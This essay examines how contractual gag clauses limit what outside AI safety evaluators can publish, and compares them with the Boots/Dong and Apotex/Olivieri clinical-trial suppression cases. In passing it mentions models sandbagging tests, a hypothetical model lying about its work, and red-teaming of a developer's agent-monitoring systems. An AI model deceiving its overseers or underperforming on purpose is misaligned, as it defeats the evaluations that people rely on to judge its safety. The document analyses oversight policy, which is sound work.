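# Contractual gag clauses and the credibility of third-party AI safety testing

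## What outside testers do and what their contracts can forbid

External evaluators test an AI model but do not work for the developer, the company that built it. The developer usually gives them access before release and unpublished information, and asks them to sign a contract in return. Some of the terms restrict what they may disclose afterwards. A gag clause, in the broad sense, is any term that lets one party block or delay the other's disclosure of what it found. Such clauses matter most for negative findings, which are results unfavourable to the developer. If a developer can withhold negative findings, the favourable reports that do appear are weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on the wording of the contracts, which the public seldom sees.

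### Who tests, and what they need

Most of the well-known evaluators are small specialist organisations. METR, a nonprofit that split off from the Alignment Research Center in late 2023, studies how much AI models can do without supervision and whether they could escape human control. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which models deceive the people who oversee them. Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, builds software for examining how models behave, and SecureBio tests whether models could help someone make a biological weapon. Governments also test models, mainly through the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). AISI reports that the government institutes' international network has completed its first guidance on good practice in evaluation.

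Outside testers do several kinds of work. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) and had found several new vulnerabilities. In June it published a summary of its pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some work consists mostly of reading a document in which the developer argues that its models are safe enough, and judging the argument.

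This work requires access that an ordinary customer cannot get. An evaluator needs the model early enough for a bad result to affect the release. It often needs a "helpful-only" version, which answers any request, because testing a model that refuses dangerous questions reveals little about what it could do if somebody broke its safeguards. It may also need the raw chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that a model may underperform in a test on purpose, and that sometimes only this text would reveal it. To answer questions about the company as a whole, the evaluator needs internal documents. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, with raw chains of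 thought, and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI inside the company.

The amount of outside testing varies widely between developers. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, names five organisations that tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 before release and one, the UK institute, that tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The longest continuous access that OpenAI or Google DeepMind gave any evaluator was between two and three weeks. The Chinese developer Z.ai said it had commissioned no such testing of its current model, and the Future of Life Institute found no public mention of DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral commissioning any.

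The developer decides whether to grant access, so it can set the terms. Money gives it less influence than access, which has no substitute. METR is funded mainly by donations and refuses those from employees of frontier AI companies, while OpenAI offers to pay its evaluators but doesn't make payment depend on the result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a profession of AI auditors, observes that access comes through individually negotiated contracts and that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

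### Why developers ask for confidentiality

Developers have real reasons for wanting a contract, the most obvious being to protect trade secrets. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large developers, recommends giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting training data and model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even knowing that an unreleased model exists is useful to a competitor. METR (2026) therefore uses animal codenames for such models and warns its staff against confirming that they do *not* have access to something, since a listener could work out by elimination what they do have access to.

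Security is also a concern, because each evaluator with access is another place attackers can steal from. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had taken one of its access keys for public models and later probed its infrastructure, though METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Some details are dangerous to publish, no matter who owns them. A report explaining exactly how a model helped with a pathogen would also help readers who want to cause harm. Preventing this does not require a developer's veto, however, because an evaluator can withhold hazardous details itself. SecureBio does so, using a fixed list of topics and advice from academics, civil society and governments.

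Evaluators also make mistakes, such as testing a wrongly configured version or misreading a safeguard, and a developer that sees the draft can point them out. OpenAI says it reviews for factual accuracy as well as confidentiality.

The last reason for confidentiality is to allow time to repair a flaw before attackers learn of it. At a workshop in October 2024, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini said that people hired to test software by breaking into it have rules on whom to tell about a weakness and when, whereas his own procedure for AI was to write a paper and post it, according to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. Developers' bug bounties, which reward outsiders for reporting flaws, have since set rules, but these differ widely. Google lets the researcher decide when to disclose but expects advance notice, according to the Future of Life Institute. OpenAI's 2026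 bounty for biological risks placed every prompt, answer and finding under a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids passing on information defined as confidential. Advance notice is enough to allow time for a repair, so an NDA covering the findings themselves needs some further justification, which may well exist for biological weapons.

Individually, these reasons support removing, correcting or delaying a passage, but they give little support to suppressing the conclusion that a model failed a test. The closest case to an exception is a model that is still secret, because even saying that it can do something new would reveal its existence to competitors. That exception ends when the model is released.

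### The terms that decide what an evaluator can report

Eight kinds of term do most of the work. The sample wordings below are illustrations, not quotations from any agreement.

| Term | What it settles | Sample wording |
|---|---|---|
| Consent clause | Whether publication needs the developer's written permission | "The Evaluator shall publish no results without the Developer's prior written approval." |
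| Definition of confidential information | What the duty of secrecy covers | "Confidential Information means all non-public information about the Developer's models, including their outputs." |
| Review period | How long the developer may read and comment before publication | "The Developer may comment on the draft for 30 days, after which the Evaluator may publish." |
| Redaction | Which passages the developer may remove | "The Developer may remove trade secrets but not results or conclusions." |
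| Notice right | Whether the evaluator may tell readers that something is missing | "The Evaluator may state that the Developer withheld material, and whether it affects the conclusions." |
| Ownership of and access to data | Who owns the results, and who may keep and analyse the records | "The Developer owns the results; the Evaluator may keep the complete test records for research." |
| Termination and surviving duties | Who may end the work, and which promises outlast it | "Either party may end this agreement at any time; the duty of confidentiality continues for two years." |
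| Non-disparagement clause | Whether the evaluator may criticise the developer, even truthfully | "The Evaluator shall make no statement that could harm the Developer's reputation." |

A strict term in a testing contract can leave a generous one with little effect, as the excerpts OpenAI published from its testing agreements in November 2025 show. They give the evaluator a right to use its work for research and academic publication on three conditions: the use is non-commercial, it discloses no confidential information, and the evaluator first submits the text for "review and approval in writing". But the definition of confidential information includes the outputs of unreleased models, whatever the evaluator created or discovered by using them, and the terms of the agreement.

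Suppose an evaluator working with an unreleased version finds that the model lies about its own work in 12% of trials. That figure is confidential, even though it reveals nothing about how OpenAI built the model, because the evaluator found it by using a non-public model. Publishing it requires written approval, and the same sentence that lets OpenAI remove a detail of the model's design also lets it remove the 12%. OpenAI says the review is meant to protect confidentiality and check facts, and several evaluators have published work after it, including METR with its GPT-5 report. But the excerpts list no permitted grounds for refusal and set no deadline for an answer, so OpenAI decides whether to use the clause to protect trade secrets or to veto conclusions. Approved reports cannot show which it does, because the public would not see the refused ones, and an evaluator that wanted to announce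 a refusal would first have to ask its lawyers whether the announcement was itself a breach.

Evaluators have two ways around the restriction. The first is to test the released model independently. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish such tests without approval, and it had given the same answer a year earlier in a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025). This is a substantial freedom because an evaluator that saw something worrying can test for it again. But it cannot use the raw chain of thought or the helpful-only version for these tests, and by then the public is already using the model. The second is to wait for the duty of secrecy to end. One of the excerpted agreements ends it two years after disclosure, except for trade secrets, which stay secret for as long as they are trade secrets. OpenAI went from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol in under a year, so a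 finding released after two years would probably be too old to be of much practical use.

Other developers have disclosed less about their terms. Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators may publish after company review and possible redaction, and xAI gave the same answer in an earlier round (Future of Life Institute, 2025). Google DeepMind writes its own summary of the evaluators' findings and decides what goes into its model documentation. Meta's terms are unknown. The answers given to the institute were boxes ticked on a questionnaire, and "possible redaction" doesn't specify whether a company may remove only details such as a server address or the test result itself.

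Some testers give developers narrower control over what they publish. SecureBio lets developers identify confidential business information in its drafts but gives them "no authority to redact our results to conceal performance or unfavorable findings". If it does redact, it indicates whether the redactions materially affect its conclusions. Without that notice, readers could not tell whether the limit on redaction had held. For its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR replaced approval of the public text with something close to a review period. It sent the companies a draft one week before publication, expressly as notice and not as a request for permission. The companies still controlled which of their non-public facts METR could include.

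Non-disparagement clauses restrict the tone of a statement, unlike the other clauses, which depend on where the information came from. An evaluator bound by one might be allowed to publish a failure rate but not to call it alarming. The Future of Life Institute criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, though that criticism concerned whistleblowers rather than evaluators.

### What silence is worth

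Readers encounter these clauses indirectly, when a developer releases a model and no evaluator reports a problem. A hypothetical example helps show how reassuring that should be. If 20 of 100 models have a serious problem, and an evaluator tests all 100, detects 80% of the problems and never raises a false alarm, it finds 16 problems and misses four.

If the evaluator is free to publish, readers hear nothing about 84 models: the 80 sound ones and the four faulty ones the evaluator missed. The chance that one of these unreported models has a problem is 4 in 84, or 4.8%, down from the 20% readers started with. If the developers block half of the negative findings, eight more faulty models go unreported, and the chance rises to 12 in 92, or 13%. If they block every negative finding, all 100 models go unreported and the chance is 20%, the same as before testing. The public has then learned nothing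 from the tests, though they may still have helped the developers, who know the results.

A notice right fixes this even if developers keep blocking findings. Each blocked finding now leads to an announcement that the developer withheld something. The models with neither a finding nor an announcement are again the 80 sound ones and the four whose problems the testers missed, so the share with a problem returns to 4.8%. Readers don't learn what the withheld problems were, but they can again treat silence about a model as evidence that it is sound.

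In general, if *p* is the initial chance of a problem, *d* the chance of detecting it and *b* the share of negative findings that the developer blocks, the chance of a problem given silence is

*p*(1 − *d*(1 − *b*)) / (1 − *pd*(1 − *b*)).

Only the product *d*(1 − *b*) matters here, so poor access does the same damage as a gag. An evaluator that catches 40% of problems and publishes them all leaves readers with the same 13% estimate as one that catches 80% when the developer blocks half of them. Keeping the contract secret also does damage, because a reader who thinks the evaluator is equally likely to be entirely free or entirely gagged should also arrive at 13%, even if the evaluator was free. Developers with generous terms therefore have a reason to publish them.

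The calculation makes several generous assumptions. It leaves out false alarms, which real tests do raise. If the evaluator wrongly flagged eight of the 80 sound AI models, a third of its 24 negative findings would be mistaken. That risk is the best argument for letting developers check the facts. Blocking is also unlikely to be random. Developers have the most reason to block the worst findings, so the hidden problems would be more serious than average. The calculation also treats each finding as either published or not, but in practice the wording can be softened to varying degrees. Although no clause required it to, METR says it refrained in some cases from making an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and that its need for good relations with the companies influenced how hard it resisted redactions.

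Public notice that a company blocked information is a remedy only if the evaluator announces every block that matters. METR's report states that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. METR itself decided what was important, and calls that a subjective judgement. It also let each company leave the exercise without public notice at any point before approving the use of its information, so readers would not have known if a company had left after a bad private report.

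Finally, the calculation assumes that readers know a test took place, and often they do not. Even when they do, the silence may have nothing to do with the developer. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that some evaluators, including the American and British government institutes in some of their testing, prefer not to share their full findings publicly. Silence for that reason should change a reader's estimate very little.

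### Why clinical trials are a useful comparison

Clinical trials have the same structure and a much longer record of disputes. A sponsor, the company that pays for the trial and usually owns the drug, contracts with an investigator, the doctor or scientist who runs it, and the investigator may find that the drug is useless or harmful. Several disputes over such findings ended with the contract terms, correspondence and suppressed results all made public, so we can trace the effect of a given clause, which is seldom possible with AI. Trials differ from AI testing in three main ways. First, an investigator must warn patients taking the drug of a danger, whatever the contract says, whereas an AI evaluator has no patients and will never meet most of the people at risk. Second, a drug company needs a regulator's approval before it can sell, so a result hidden from the public may still reach an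 official with the power to act on it. American AI developers need no comparable approval to release a model, although the government can intervene afterwards. The Future of Life Institute notes that in June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 within days of its release. Third, medical journals largely decide what counts as published, so their editors can impose conditions on the contracts behind a paper. AI evaluators mostly publish on their own websites or in the developer's documentation, where no outside editor can ask to see their contracts.

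## Boots and Betty Dong: a study that needed the company's consent

In 1988 Betty Dong, a clinical pharmacist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), agreed to run a trial whose results she could publish only with the sponsor's written permission. The results went against the sponsor, and doctors could not read them until more than six years after she reported them to the company. The fullest account is Drummond Rennie's editorial *Thyroid Storm* (1997) in *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association. Rennie worked at Dong's university and was a deputy editor of the journal that had accepted her paper, so he was not neutral, but he drew on the letters and memos the two sides had exchanged.

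### The contract

The drug was levothyroxine, a synthetic hormone for people whose thyroid glands make too little. Synthroid, the oldest synthetic version, had about 85% of an American market worth $600 million a year, although its rivals cost much less. Its maker claimed the rivals were not bioequivalent, meaning they did not deliver the same amount of hormone into the blood at the same rate. Thyroid extracts had been on sale before the drug law of 1938, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had never set a standard for levothyroxine that anyone could use to check this claim.

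Flint Laboratories, which then made Synthroid, wanted a trial that would prove the drug superior. It chose Dong, who in 1986 had reported that hormone content varied widely between products and had preferred two brands, one of them Synthroid. Flint paid $250,000, and both sides expected the results to favor Synthroid. The contract they signed in May 1988 fixed the design and the statistical methods. It also made the data confidential, "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent from Flint Laboratories". Like the approval clause in OpenAI's published excerpts, this clause listed no grounds for refusal and set no deadline for an answer.

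University policy forbade such a clause. It allowed a sponsor 30 days to comment on a manuscript, and 60 more if it needed to file a patent application. Dong told Rennie that she had assumed the clause was routine, and similar terms were common. In a Carnegie Mellon sample that Rennie cites, 35% of agreements at university-industry research centres let the sponsor delete information from publications. UCSF did not generally require central review of these contracts until 1993, and its lawyers saw Dong's only after she had signed it. One of the lawyers, Joe Cowan, then told her that the clause would not prevent publication and that the university would defend her if problems arose, according to the consumer group Public Citizen's May 1996 *Letter Urging FDA to Review Safety and Efficacy of Pharmaceuticals*.

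### The trial and the company's objections

The trial compared Synthroid with a cheaper brand, Levoxine, and two generics. Dong, Hauck and colleagues (1997) describe it in *Bioequivalence of generic and brand-name levothyroxine products in the treatment of hypothyroidism*. The 22 patients, all women, took each product for six weeks at their usual dose, in random order, so each served as her own comparison. The investigators did not know who was taking which product until they had finished the analysis. They measured the peak level of thyroid hormones in the blood, the time to reach it and the total exposure.

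Under the FDA's general criterion, two products are bioequivalent if the ratio between them, including its margin of error, lies between 0.8 and 1.25. Every pair passed, and the results also fell within a much narrower range of 0.95 to 1.07. Synthroid raised one hormone somewhat faster, but the difference was not statistically significant. Dong and her colleagues concluded that most patients could take any of the four products.

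By then Boots Pharmaceuticals owned Flint. Rennie reports that Boots's monitors had visited about three times a year and raised only small problems. After Dong sent the results at the end of 1990, the company spent four years trying to discredit the study. It complained to UCSF's chancellor, every vice chancellor and several heads of department. It alleged breaches of research ethics but did not respond when the university asked for specifics it could investigate. Two university inquiries in 1992 found only minor, easily corrected problems, and in August 1994 UCSF told Boots that there was no reason to suppress the paper.

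The company's scientific case still deserves a hearing. FDA's *Synthroid Meeting Minutes* (1997) list five objections that the company presented in December 1996:

- The investigators had not established that the tablets contained equal amounts of hormone, and their assay was unreliable.
- Seventeen patients lacked the two earlier blood tests that the protocol required.
- Nobody had controlled for the timing of meals.
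- Tablet counts showed that patients had not taken the drugs as instructed.
- The investigators had not properly evaluated reports of thyroid symptoms.

UCSF had already concluded that the departures from the protocol were minor, and that Boots had known about them at the time and had agreed to the statistical methods. *JAMA* sent the paper to five reviewers, some of whom disclosed that they were consultants to Boots, and accepted it after revision. The FDA promised to review the objections but did not rule on them at the meeting.

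Another objection, which is harder to dismiss, concerns thyrotropin, the hormone doctors measure to adjust levothyroxine doses. It rises when the body has too little thyroid hormone and falls when it has too much. Dong's team measured thyrotropin but did not report the figures in the paper. Katz and Scherger (1998), in *Levothyroxine Bioequivalence*, pointed out that of 21 women with normal levels at the start, 11 were outside the normal range in each of the last two treatment periods. Two other doctors, Schellhase and Ellsworth, replied that these figures did not show Synthroid to be steadier than its rivals. They are right, because the figures are grouped by period, not by product. But Rennie accepted that individual thyrotropin levels had differed and that this might matter to a patient changing brands. The trial therefore supports bioequivalence under the FDA's criterion better than it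 supports switching freely between products, a difference doctors could debate only once they had the paper.

### Accepted, then withdrawn

Dong and six co-authors submitted the paper in April 1994. They told *JAMA* that Boots was very critical of the study, but did not mention the clause. The journal accepted the paper in November and scheduled it for 25 January 1995. On 13 January Dong withdrew it, citing "impending legal action" by Boots.

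A new university lawyer had taken over from Cowan, and UCSF had just told Dong that it would not defend the authors if Boots sued. Public Citizen reports that Gilbert Mayor, a research director at Boots, had phoned Dong's co-author Francis Greenspan that autumn and threatened to sue. The company denied making threats. Boots was also negotiating to sell its drug business, and the university feared that Boots could claim large damages if the paper appeared. In March 1995 the German company BASF bought the business for $1.4 billion and merged it into its subsidiary Knoll.

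That summer the company published its own analysis. Mayor, Orlando and Kurtz (1995), in *Limitations of Levothyroxine Bioequivalence Evaluation*, reanalysed the UCSF data without crediting the people who had collected it. The paper appeared in a new journal of which Mayor was an associate editor. Their unadjusted comparison of thyroid hormone levels also made the products look equivalent, but the equivalence disappeared when they subtracted the hormone already in each patient's blood before the dose. They subtracted it because a patient's own gland may still be producing hormone, which can hide differences between tablets. Public Citizen answered that treatment virtually shuts the gland down, and that the subtraction had produced negative hormone levels, which are biologically meaningless. Readers could not compare the two analyses because only the company's was in print.

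The company also used the lack of published evidence to market Synthroid while it withheld permission to publish Dong's study. An April 1996 advertisement that Public Citizen attached to its letter told pharmacists that "no adequate and well-controlled studies" had demonstrated bioequivalence. In July 1995 Knoll had told the FDA that it knew of no study, published or even conducted, that met the demanding criteria its own researchers had described. Knoll may have believed that Dong's study was too flawed to count, but the FDA later concluded that it met those criteria.

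The clause restricted conversation as well as publication. The American Thyroid Association debated a motion asking Knoll to release the paper, but Greenspan stayed away, partly because the contract forbade him to discuss the study. The association received more than 60% of its commercial sponsorship from Knoll, and the motion narrowly failed.

### Press, regulator and journal

Ralph King of the *Wall Street Journal* made the dispute public on 25 April 1996. Customers filed the first class action that month. On 7 November the FDA told Knoll that it had broken the law by misbranding Synthroid. Knoll had promoted the drug with a 1992 article by company researchers while holding Dong's contrary results. The article was based on 48 hours of measurements in healthy volunteers. On 25 November Knoll's president, Carter Eckert, met UCSF's chancellor, and the company agreed not to block the paper.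 *JAMA* published it on 16 April 1997 with its content unchanged, alongside one letter from Knoll apologising for the delay and another disputing the conclusions.

Sternberg (1997), in *Release of Study Ends Drug Fracas*, credits the newspaper with getting the study released. Eckert wrote that Knoll released it partly because many doctors had accepted the press account as fact, and publication would let them judge the study for themselves. Yet Knoll held out for seven months after King's article and gave way 18 days after the FDA's letter. The FDA had already objected to the 1992 article in August 1994, but Dong's paper was still suppressed. Most likely, the press made the withheld study a public issue and the FDA then made withholding it legally dangerous, though the class actions were also adding pressure.

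*JAMA* had the paper in proof but could not print it without the authors' agreement. Its editors stayed quiet even after the story broke because the journal had a rule against discussing unpublished papers. Journal editors discussed the case at a meeting in June 1996, five years before they adopted a joint rule on contracts that require a company's consent to publish.

No court ruled on the clause, and the paper appeared because the company finally consented. Even after that agreement, according to the FDA's minutes, Knoll offered only to consider waiving confidentiality so that the investigators could speak to the FDA about their own study.

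### What the delay cost

The results reached the public six years and four months after Boots received them, and two years and three months after the cancelled publication date. The university's policy would have given the company 30 days to comment.

Estimates of the cost to patients vary widely. Dong's team calculated that substituting the cheaper products could save $356 million a year. The Los Angeles Times article *Drug Firm Suppressed Test Data for Years, Doctors Say* (1997) put the possible cost of the entire delay at more than $2 billion. Public Citizen estimated a cost of at least $258 million in wholesale prices between 1993 and 1996, assuming Synthroid's market share would have fallen to 25%.

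All these figures depend on doctors changing what they prescribed, and for years most did not. Almost four months after publication, a Knoll spokeswoman said sales were unchanged (Grace, 1997, *Drug company agrees to pay $135 million to Synthroid users*). Synthroid still had 82% of levothyroxine prescriptions in March 2005, according to Public Citizen's *Testimony on Levothyroxine Sodium (Synthroid) Therapeutic Equivalence*. The true loss was therefore probably well below $2 billion, although the extra years of unopposed marketing may have helped entrench the habit of prescribing Synthroid.

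In August 2000 a federal judge approved $87.4 million from Knoll for consumers, who received the money in autumn 2003, according to *Synthroid Marketing*, an account by Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms. The trade newsletter Pink Sheet, in *Knoll Synthroid*, put the payment to insurers and other third-party payers at about $46 million. Knoll also agreed to pay $41.8 million to 37 states, according to Pink Sheet's *Knoll Synthroid settlement*, and $27.5 million to two pharmacy organisations, according to *Knoll pays millions in settlement to pharmacies* (1999). These payments total a little over $200 million, less than the $235 million in wholesale sales that Public Citizen attributes to Synthroid for 1993 alone. Boots had sold the business before the public knew about the study.

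Dong spent years answering the company's complaints. Mayor wrote to *JAMA* and other journals disparaging her and the study, and the company hired private investigators to look for conflicts of interest among the researchers, who had none. In autumn 1995 the university denied her a hearing on the matter before its promotion and tenure committee. Some colleagues thought she had brought the trouble on herself by signing the contract.

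### The clause or the university?

The university defended the paper in August 1994 and told Dong to withdraw it five months later. The same clause was in force both times, so its wording alone cannot explain the withdrawal. The university's lawyer and the amount of money at risk had changed. But the clause also gave Boots its grounds to sue. Without it, the university would have had much less to fear, and Dong would have needed the university's protection much less.

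It is unclear whether Boots formally refused permission at that point, but the prospect of a lawsuit was enough to stop publication. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that Boots executives invoked the clause, whereas Rennie writes that the university was convinced the company would forbid publication.

Rennie believed that Boots would probably not have sued if the university had supported its researchers, because of the bad publicity. That is plausible, but in January 1995 Boots had a $1.4 billion sale to protect, and a university lawyer could reasonably have expected it to sue. The university also had a legal argument for not supporting them. California law required it to defend its employees, but it read the contract to mean that this duty would lapse if they published against its advice. Cowan had read the same contract differently, reasoning that the company had knowingly hired a university,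 where researchers have a duty to publish, and that the clause conflicted with the purpose of the research.

UCSF could have asked a judge to decide between these readings before publication. The idea came up, but the researchers expected a long court battle and feared they would still have to face any later lawsuit alone. The university did not keep Cowan's assurance when it had to act on it. An evaluator relying on a similar promise would need it to be binding before testing begins, and a small nonprofit may have no larger institution to make that promise.

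## Apotex and Nancy Olivieri: confidentiality against the duty to warn patients

In May 1996 the Canadian drug company Apotex stopped two trials of its drug in Toronto and threatened to sue the investigator, Nancy Olivieri, if she told patients that the drug was losing its effect. Like Betty Dong, she had signed a contract that required the sponsor's consent to publish. But Olivieri had patients taking the drug, and she told them within about two months.

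The main account is *The Olivieri Report* from the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT, 2024), the online copy of a report that the academics Jon Thompson, Patricia Baird and Jocelyn Downie completed in 2001. CAUT set up their inquiry after helping Olivieri for most of a year, so it was not neutral. But the three academics could use Olivieri's own papers, which earlier reviewers had not seen, and they quote the company's letters at length.

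### The drug and the trials

People with thalassemia major, an inherited blood disease, need regular transfusions. Iron from the transfused blood builds up and over the years damages the heart, liver and glands. Without treatment, patients usually die of cardiac arrest. The standard drug, deferoxamine, removes the iron, but patients must infuse it slowly under the skin, and many teenagers and young adults stop using it. Deferiprone, the drug in dispute, also removes iron and can be taken by mouth.

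Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, began a publicly funded pilot study in 1989 with patients who could not or would not take deferoxamine. When she applied for funding for a larger trial, Canada's Medical Research Council suggested finding an industrial partner. Her colleague Gideon Koren brought in Apotex through Michael Spino, a vice-president of the company who was also a professor at the University of Toronto. Apotex made generic drugs and wanted to develop an original drug of its own. In April 1995 Olivieri and her colleagues published encouraging results in the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

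Her main measure was liver iron concentration, which the team checked every year, often by needle biopsy. According to the inquiry, no other trials of deferiprone had measured liver iron and examined liver tissue before treatment began. The Toronto patients were therefore the most likely to reveal any problem with the drug that developed slowly.

### Three contracts, two confidentiality clauses

News stories usually mention one confidentiality agreement. In fact Olivieri had three contracts with Apotex, known by the code names of the trials.

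| Contract | Work | Confidentiality | Duration after the contract ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| LA-01, April 1993 | A randomised comparison of deferiprone with deferoxamine in 66 patients | All information secret; no publication without Apotex's written approval | One year |
| LA-02, June 1995 | Advice on a one-year safety trial, mostly in Italy, in which Olivieri treated no patients | All information secret; Apotex not to refuse consent to publish unreasonably | Three years |
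| LA-03, October 1995 | Long-term follow-up of the pilot patients | None; the trial protocol let Apotex review papers but not block them | None |

Olivieri found both risks she reported in data from LA-03, the trial without a confidentiality clause. The LA-03 contract also stated that it replaced any earlier agreement about those patients. Apotex therefore had no contractual basis for keeping either risk secret, but nobody seems to have noticed at the time. Her lawyers did not raise the point, and the hospital apparently did not review the contracts in detail when the threats began. A later reviewer also assumed that the 1993 clause covered both trials.

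The 1993 clause allowed disclosure to a regulator only for the purpose of getting the drug approved, which would hardly cover a warning. Its duration was also unclear, since it kept secret whatever the investigators learned "during the term of this agreement and for a period of one year thereafter". The inquiry read this as a ban lasting one year, but it could also mean that anything learned in that period stayed secret permanently. Apotex was still relying on the clause in court in June 2000, three years after the ban had expired on the inquiry's reading.

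Olivieri later called signing the contract a "very, very naïve mistake". Asking her institutions first would probably not have helped, because University of Toronto policy had allowed sponsors to delay publication for 12 months since 1975. The hospital's research ethics board, which approves studies on human subjects, had seen only the trial's protocol, which encouraged the investigators to publish.

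### Ending the trials

By February 1996, 12 of the 19 long-term patients whose data Olivieri analysed had too much iron in their livers. In three, the level was rising. In three more it had settled above 15 milligrams per gram of dry tissue, where the risk of complications and death is much higher, and in six it had settled above the desirable limit of 7. Spino judged from the same figures that about 75% of the patients were responding adequately, and argued that this was a good result for people who had no other treatment. Olivieri replied that some of them could take deferoxamine.

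On 12 February Spino agreed that the ethics board should see the data. Two days later he said a report would be premature and might alarm the board. Olivieri reported anyway, and on 9 April the board's chair, Stanley Zlotkin, directed her to rewrite the patients' consent forms and to inform the Canadian regulator and the patients' other doctors. When Spino asked him to reconsider, Zlotkin answered that his job was to protect patients.

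Meanwhile, Apotex was discussing an extension of the randomised trial, and on 8 May it asked for a new budget. Olivieri sent one on 20 May, with consent forms explaining that deferiprone had kept iron at acceptable levels in only a minority of the long-term patients. Four days later Apotex ended both Toronto trials and her consulting contract and ordered the hospital pharmacy to return the drug. Spino left a message on her voicemail threatening legal action if she gave that information to patients. In June he wrote to Gary Brittenham, the American blood specialist who measured liver iron for the trials, that Apotex "could not allow such information to be transmitted to patients".

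In 1998 Apotex told regulators that it had ended the trials because Olivieri had broken their protocols. The inquiry did not accept this explanation. Apotex had repeatedly given its original reason at the time, and by its own account it had found most of the alleged violations only after the trials ended. The inquiry did not decide whether there had been violations serious enough to compromise the data.

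Apotex was entitled to end the trials, but doing so punished the investigator and also stopped the research that could have settled the disagreement. Olivieri wanted to find out why the drug failed in some patients, and a panel of experts chosen and paid by Apotex recommended restarting the trials for much the same purpose. Apotex refused. An AI developer that can withdraw access at any time can similarly stop an evaluator from checking a worrying result. If the duty of secrecy survives the contract, it also prevents the evaluator from disclosing the result they already have.

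Termination also put the patients' supply of deferiprone at risk. The university's dean of medicine, Arnold Aberman, persuaded Apotex to provide it through a government scheme for emergency access to unapproved drugs. Apotex interrupted the supply again in October 1996, and some patients ran out. Olivieri's data manager reported that Spino was worried about her analysing and publishing the results, but the inquiry could not confirm this.

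### How the findings came out

Olivieri got legal help from the Canadian Medical Protective Association, a mutual organisation that defends doctors. Its lawyers wanted to keep her from being sued, so they advised her to tell Apotex first, wait for its response and document what obliged her to make each disclosure. By late July 1996 she had informed the patients and their doctors. In August the association agreed to cover her if she went to the Canadian regulator, which she did on the 14th.

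The regulator would not promise to alert its counterparts in other countries where patients were taking the drug. Olivieri then persuaded the association to support publication as well, with help from two prominent blood specialists, David Weatherall of Oxford and David Nathan of Harvard. Apotex told her that her claims "may have ramifications on the commercial viability of this product" and again threatened action. She presented results from both trials to the American Society of Hematology in December 1996, ten months after sending Apotex her analysis. The randomised trial also went against deferiprone, which worked significantly less well than deferoxamine among the 26 patients who had been in the trial for at least two years. The 1993 clause did cover those results, so Olivieri took a greater contractual risk by presenting them.

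At that meeting she also raised a new concern, because Brittenham had just read that a chemically similar drug had worsened liver scarring in animals. Back in Toronto, the pathologist Ross Cameron examined old tissue samples from 19 long-term patients and concluded that deferiprone was probably making scarring worse in some of them. This time Olivieri began telling patients the same day she informed Apotex, 4 February 1997, and she wrote to regulators in four countries on 24 February.

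Apotex's lawyers had asked Olivieri to hold back the finding until a liver specialist chosen by the company could check the samples. On her own lawyers' advice, she withdrew summaries of the finding from two conferences and took her name off a third, which Brittenham presented. Then she learned that Koren and an Apotex employee were about to use data from her trials to tell one of those conferences, in Malta, that deferiprone was safe and effective. She resubmitted her summary and spoke there in April. At least one group, in Switzerland, then checked its own patients for scarring. The full paper appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in August 1998.

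Dong's results took more than six years to reach other doctors, and Olivieri's first warning took ten months. She had the patients' records and lawyers who would defend her even if she published without consent. But the delay mattered, and the threats partly worked even though the contract for the long-term trial didn't support them.

### Why a duty to patients might override a contract

The case for warning the patients can be set out in five steps:

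1. Patients agree to join a trial on the basis of what they know about its risks. If the investigator withholds something new that might change their minds, they are no longer giving informed consent.
2. An investigator with reasonable grounds to suspect a new risk must therefore tell them, whether or not the sponsor agrees.
3. Losing the drug's effect counts as a risk, because excess iron can kill.
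4. Courts will not enforce a contract term that conflicts with public policy, and a term that stops a doctor from warning patients of a serious risk does.
5. The confidentiality clause therefore could not stop Olivieri from warning her patients.

Apotex objected mainly to the second step. It said the dispute was a scientific disagreement and that Olivieri would be misinforming patients. A false alarm could have hurt these patients, who had already rejected the standard treatment, because some might have stopped taking the only drug they would accept. But a doctor can explain the disagreement to patients along with the risk. If disagreement were enough to suspend the duty to warn, any sponsor could block a warning by disputing it. Olivieri offered to include Apotex's letters with her report to the ethics board, and after the trials ended she kept prescribing deferiprone to patients who seemed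 to benefit from it and who accepted the risk.

The fourth step had some legal support, but no court ruled on it. Daniel Soberman, a former dean of law at Queen's University in Ontario, advised the inquiry that the 1993 clause was "illegal and void" to the extent that it stopped a doctor from telling a patient about a material or significant risk. The hospital's lawyers had been less definite in 1997, saying a full answer would depend on whether there were public policy concerns. Apotex never tested the clause in court during the one-year ban.

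Soberman's opinion also covered only what a doctor tells a patient. Publishing the findings required the broader argument that people elsewhere were taking the drug and their doctors needed to know. Olivieri's lawyers told Apotex in August 1996 that this public interest overrode any duty of confidentiality. The argument is reasonable, especially after the regulator declined to pass on the warning, but it is harder to turn into a definite legal right. An AI evaluator would have to rely on a similar argument unless a whistleblower law applied.

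### Was Olivieri right about the drug?

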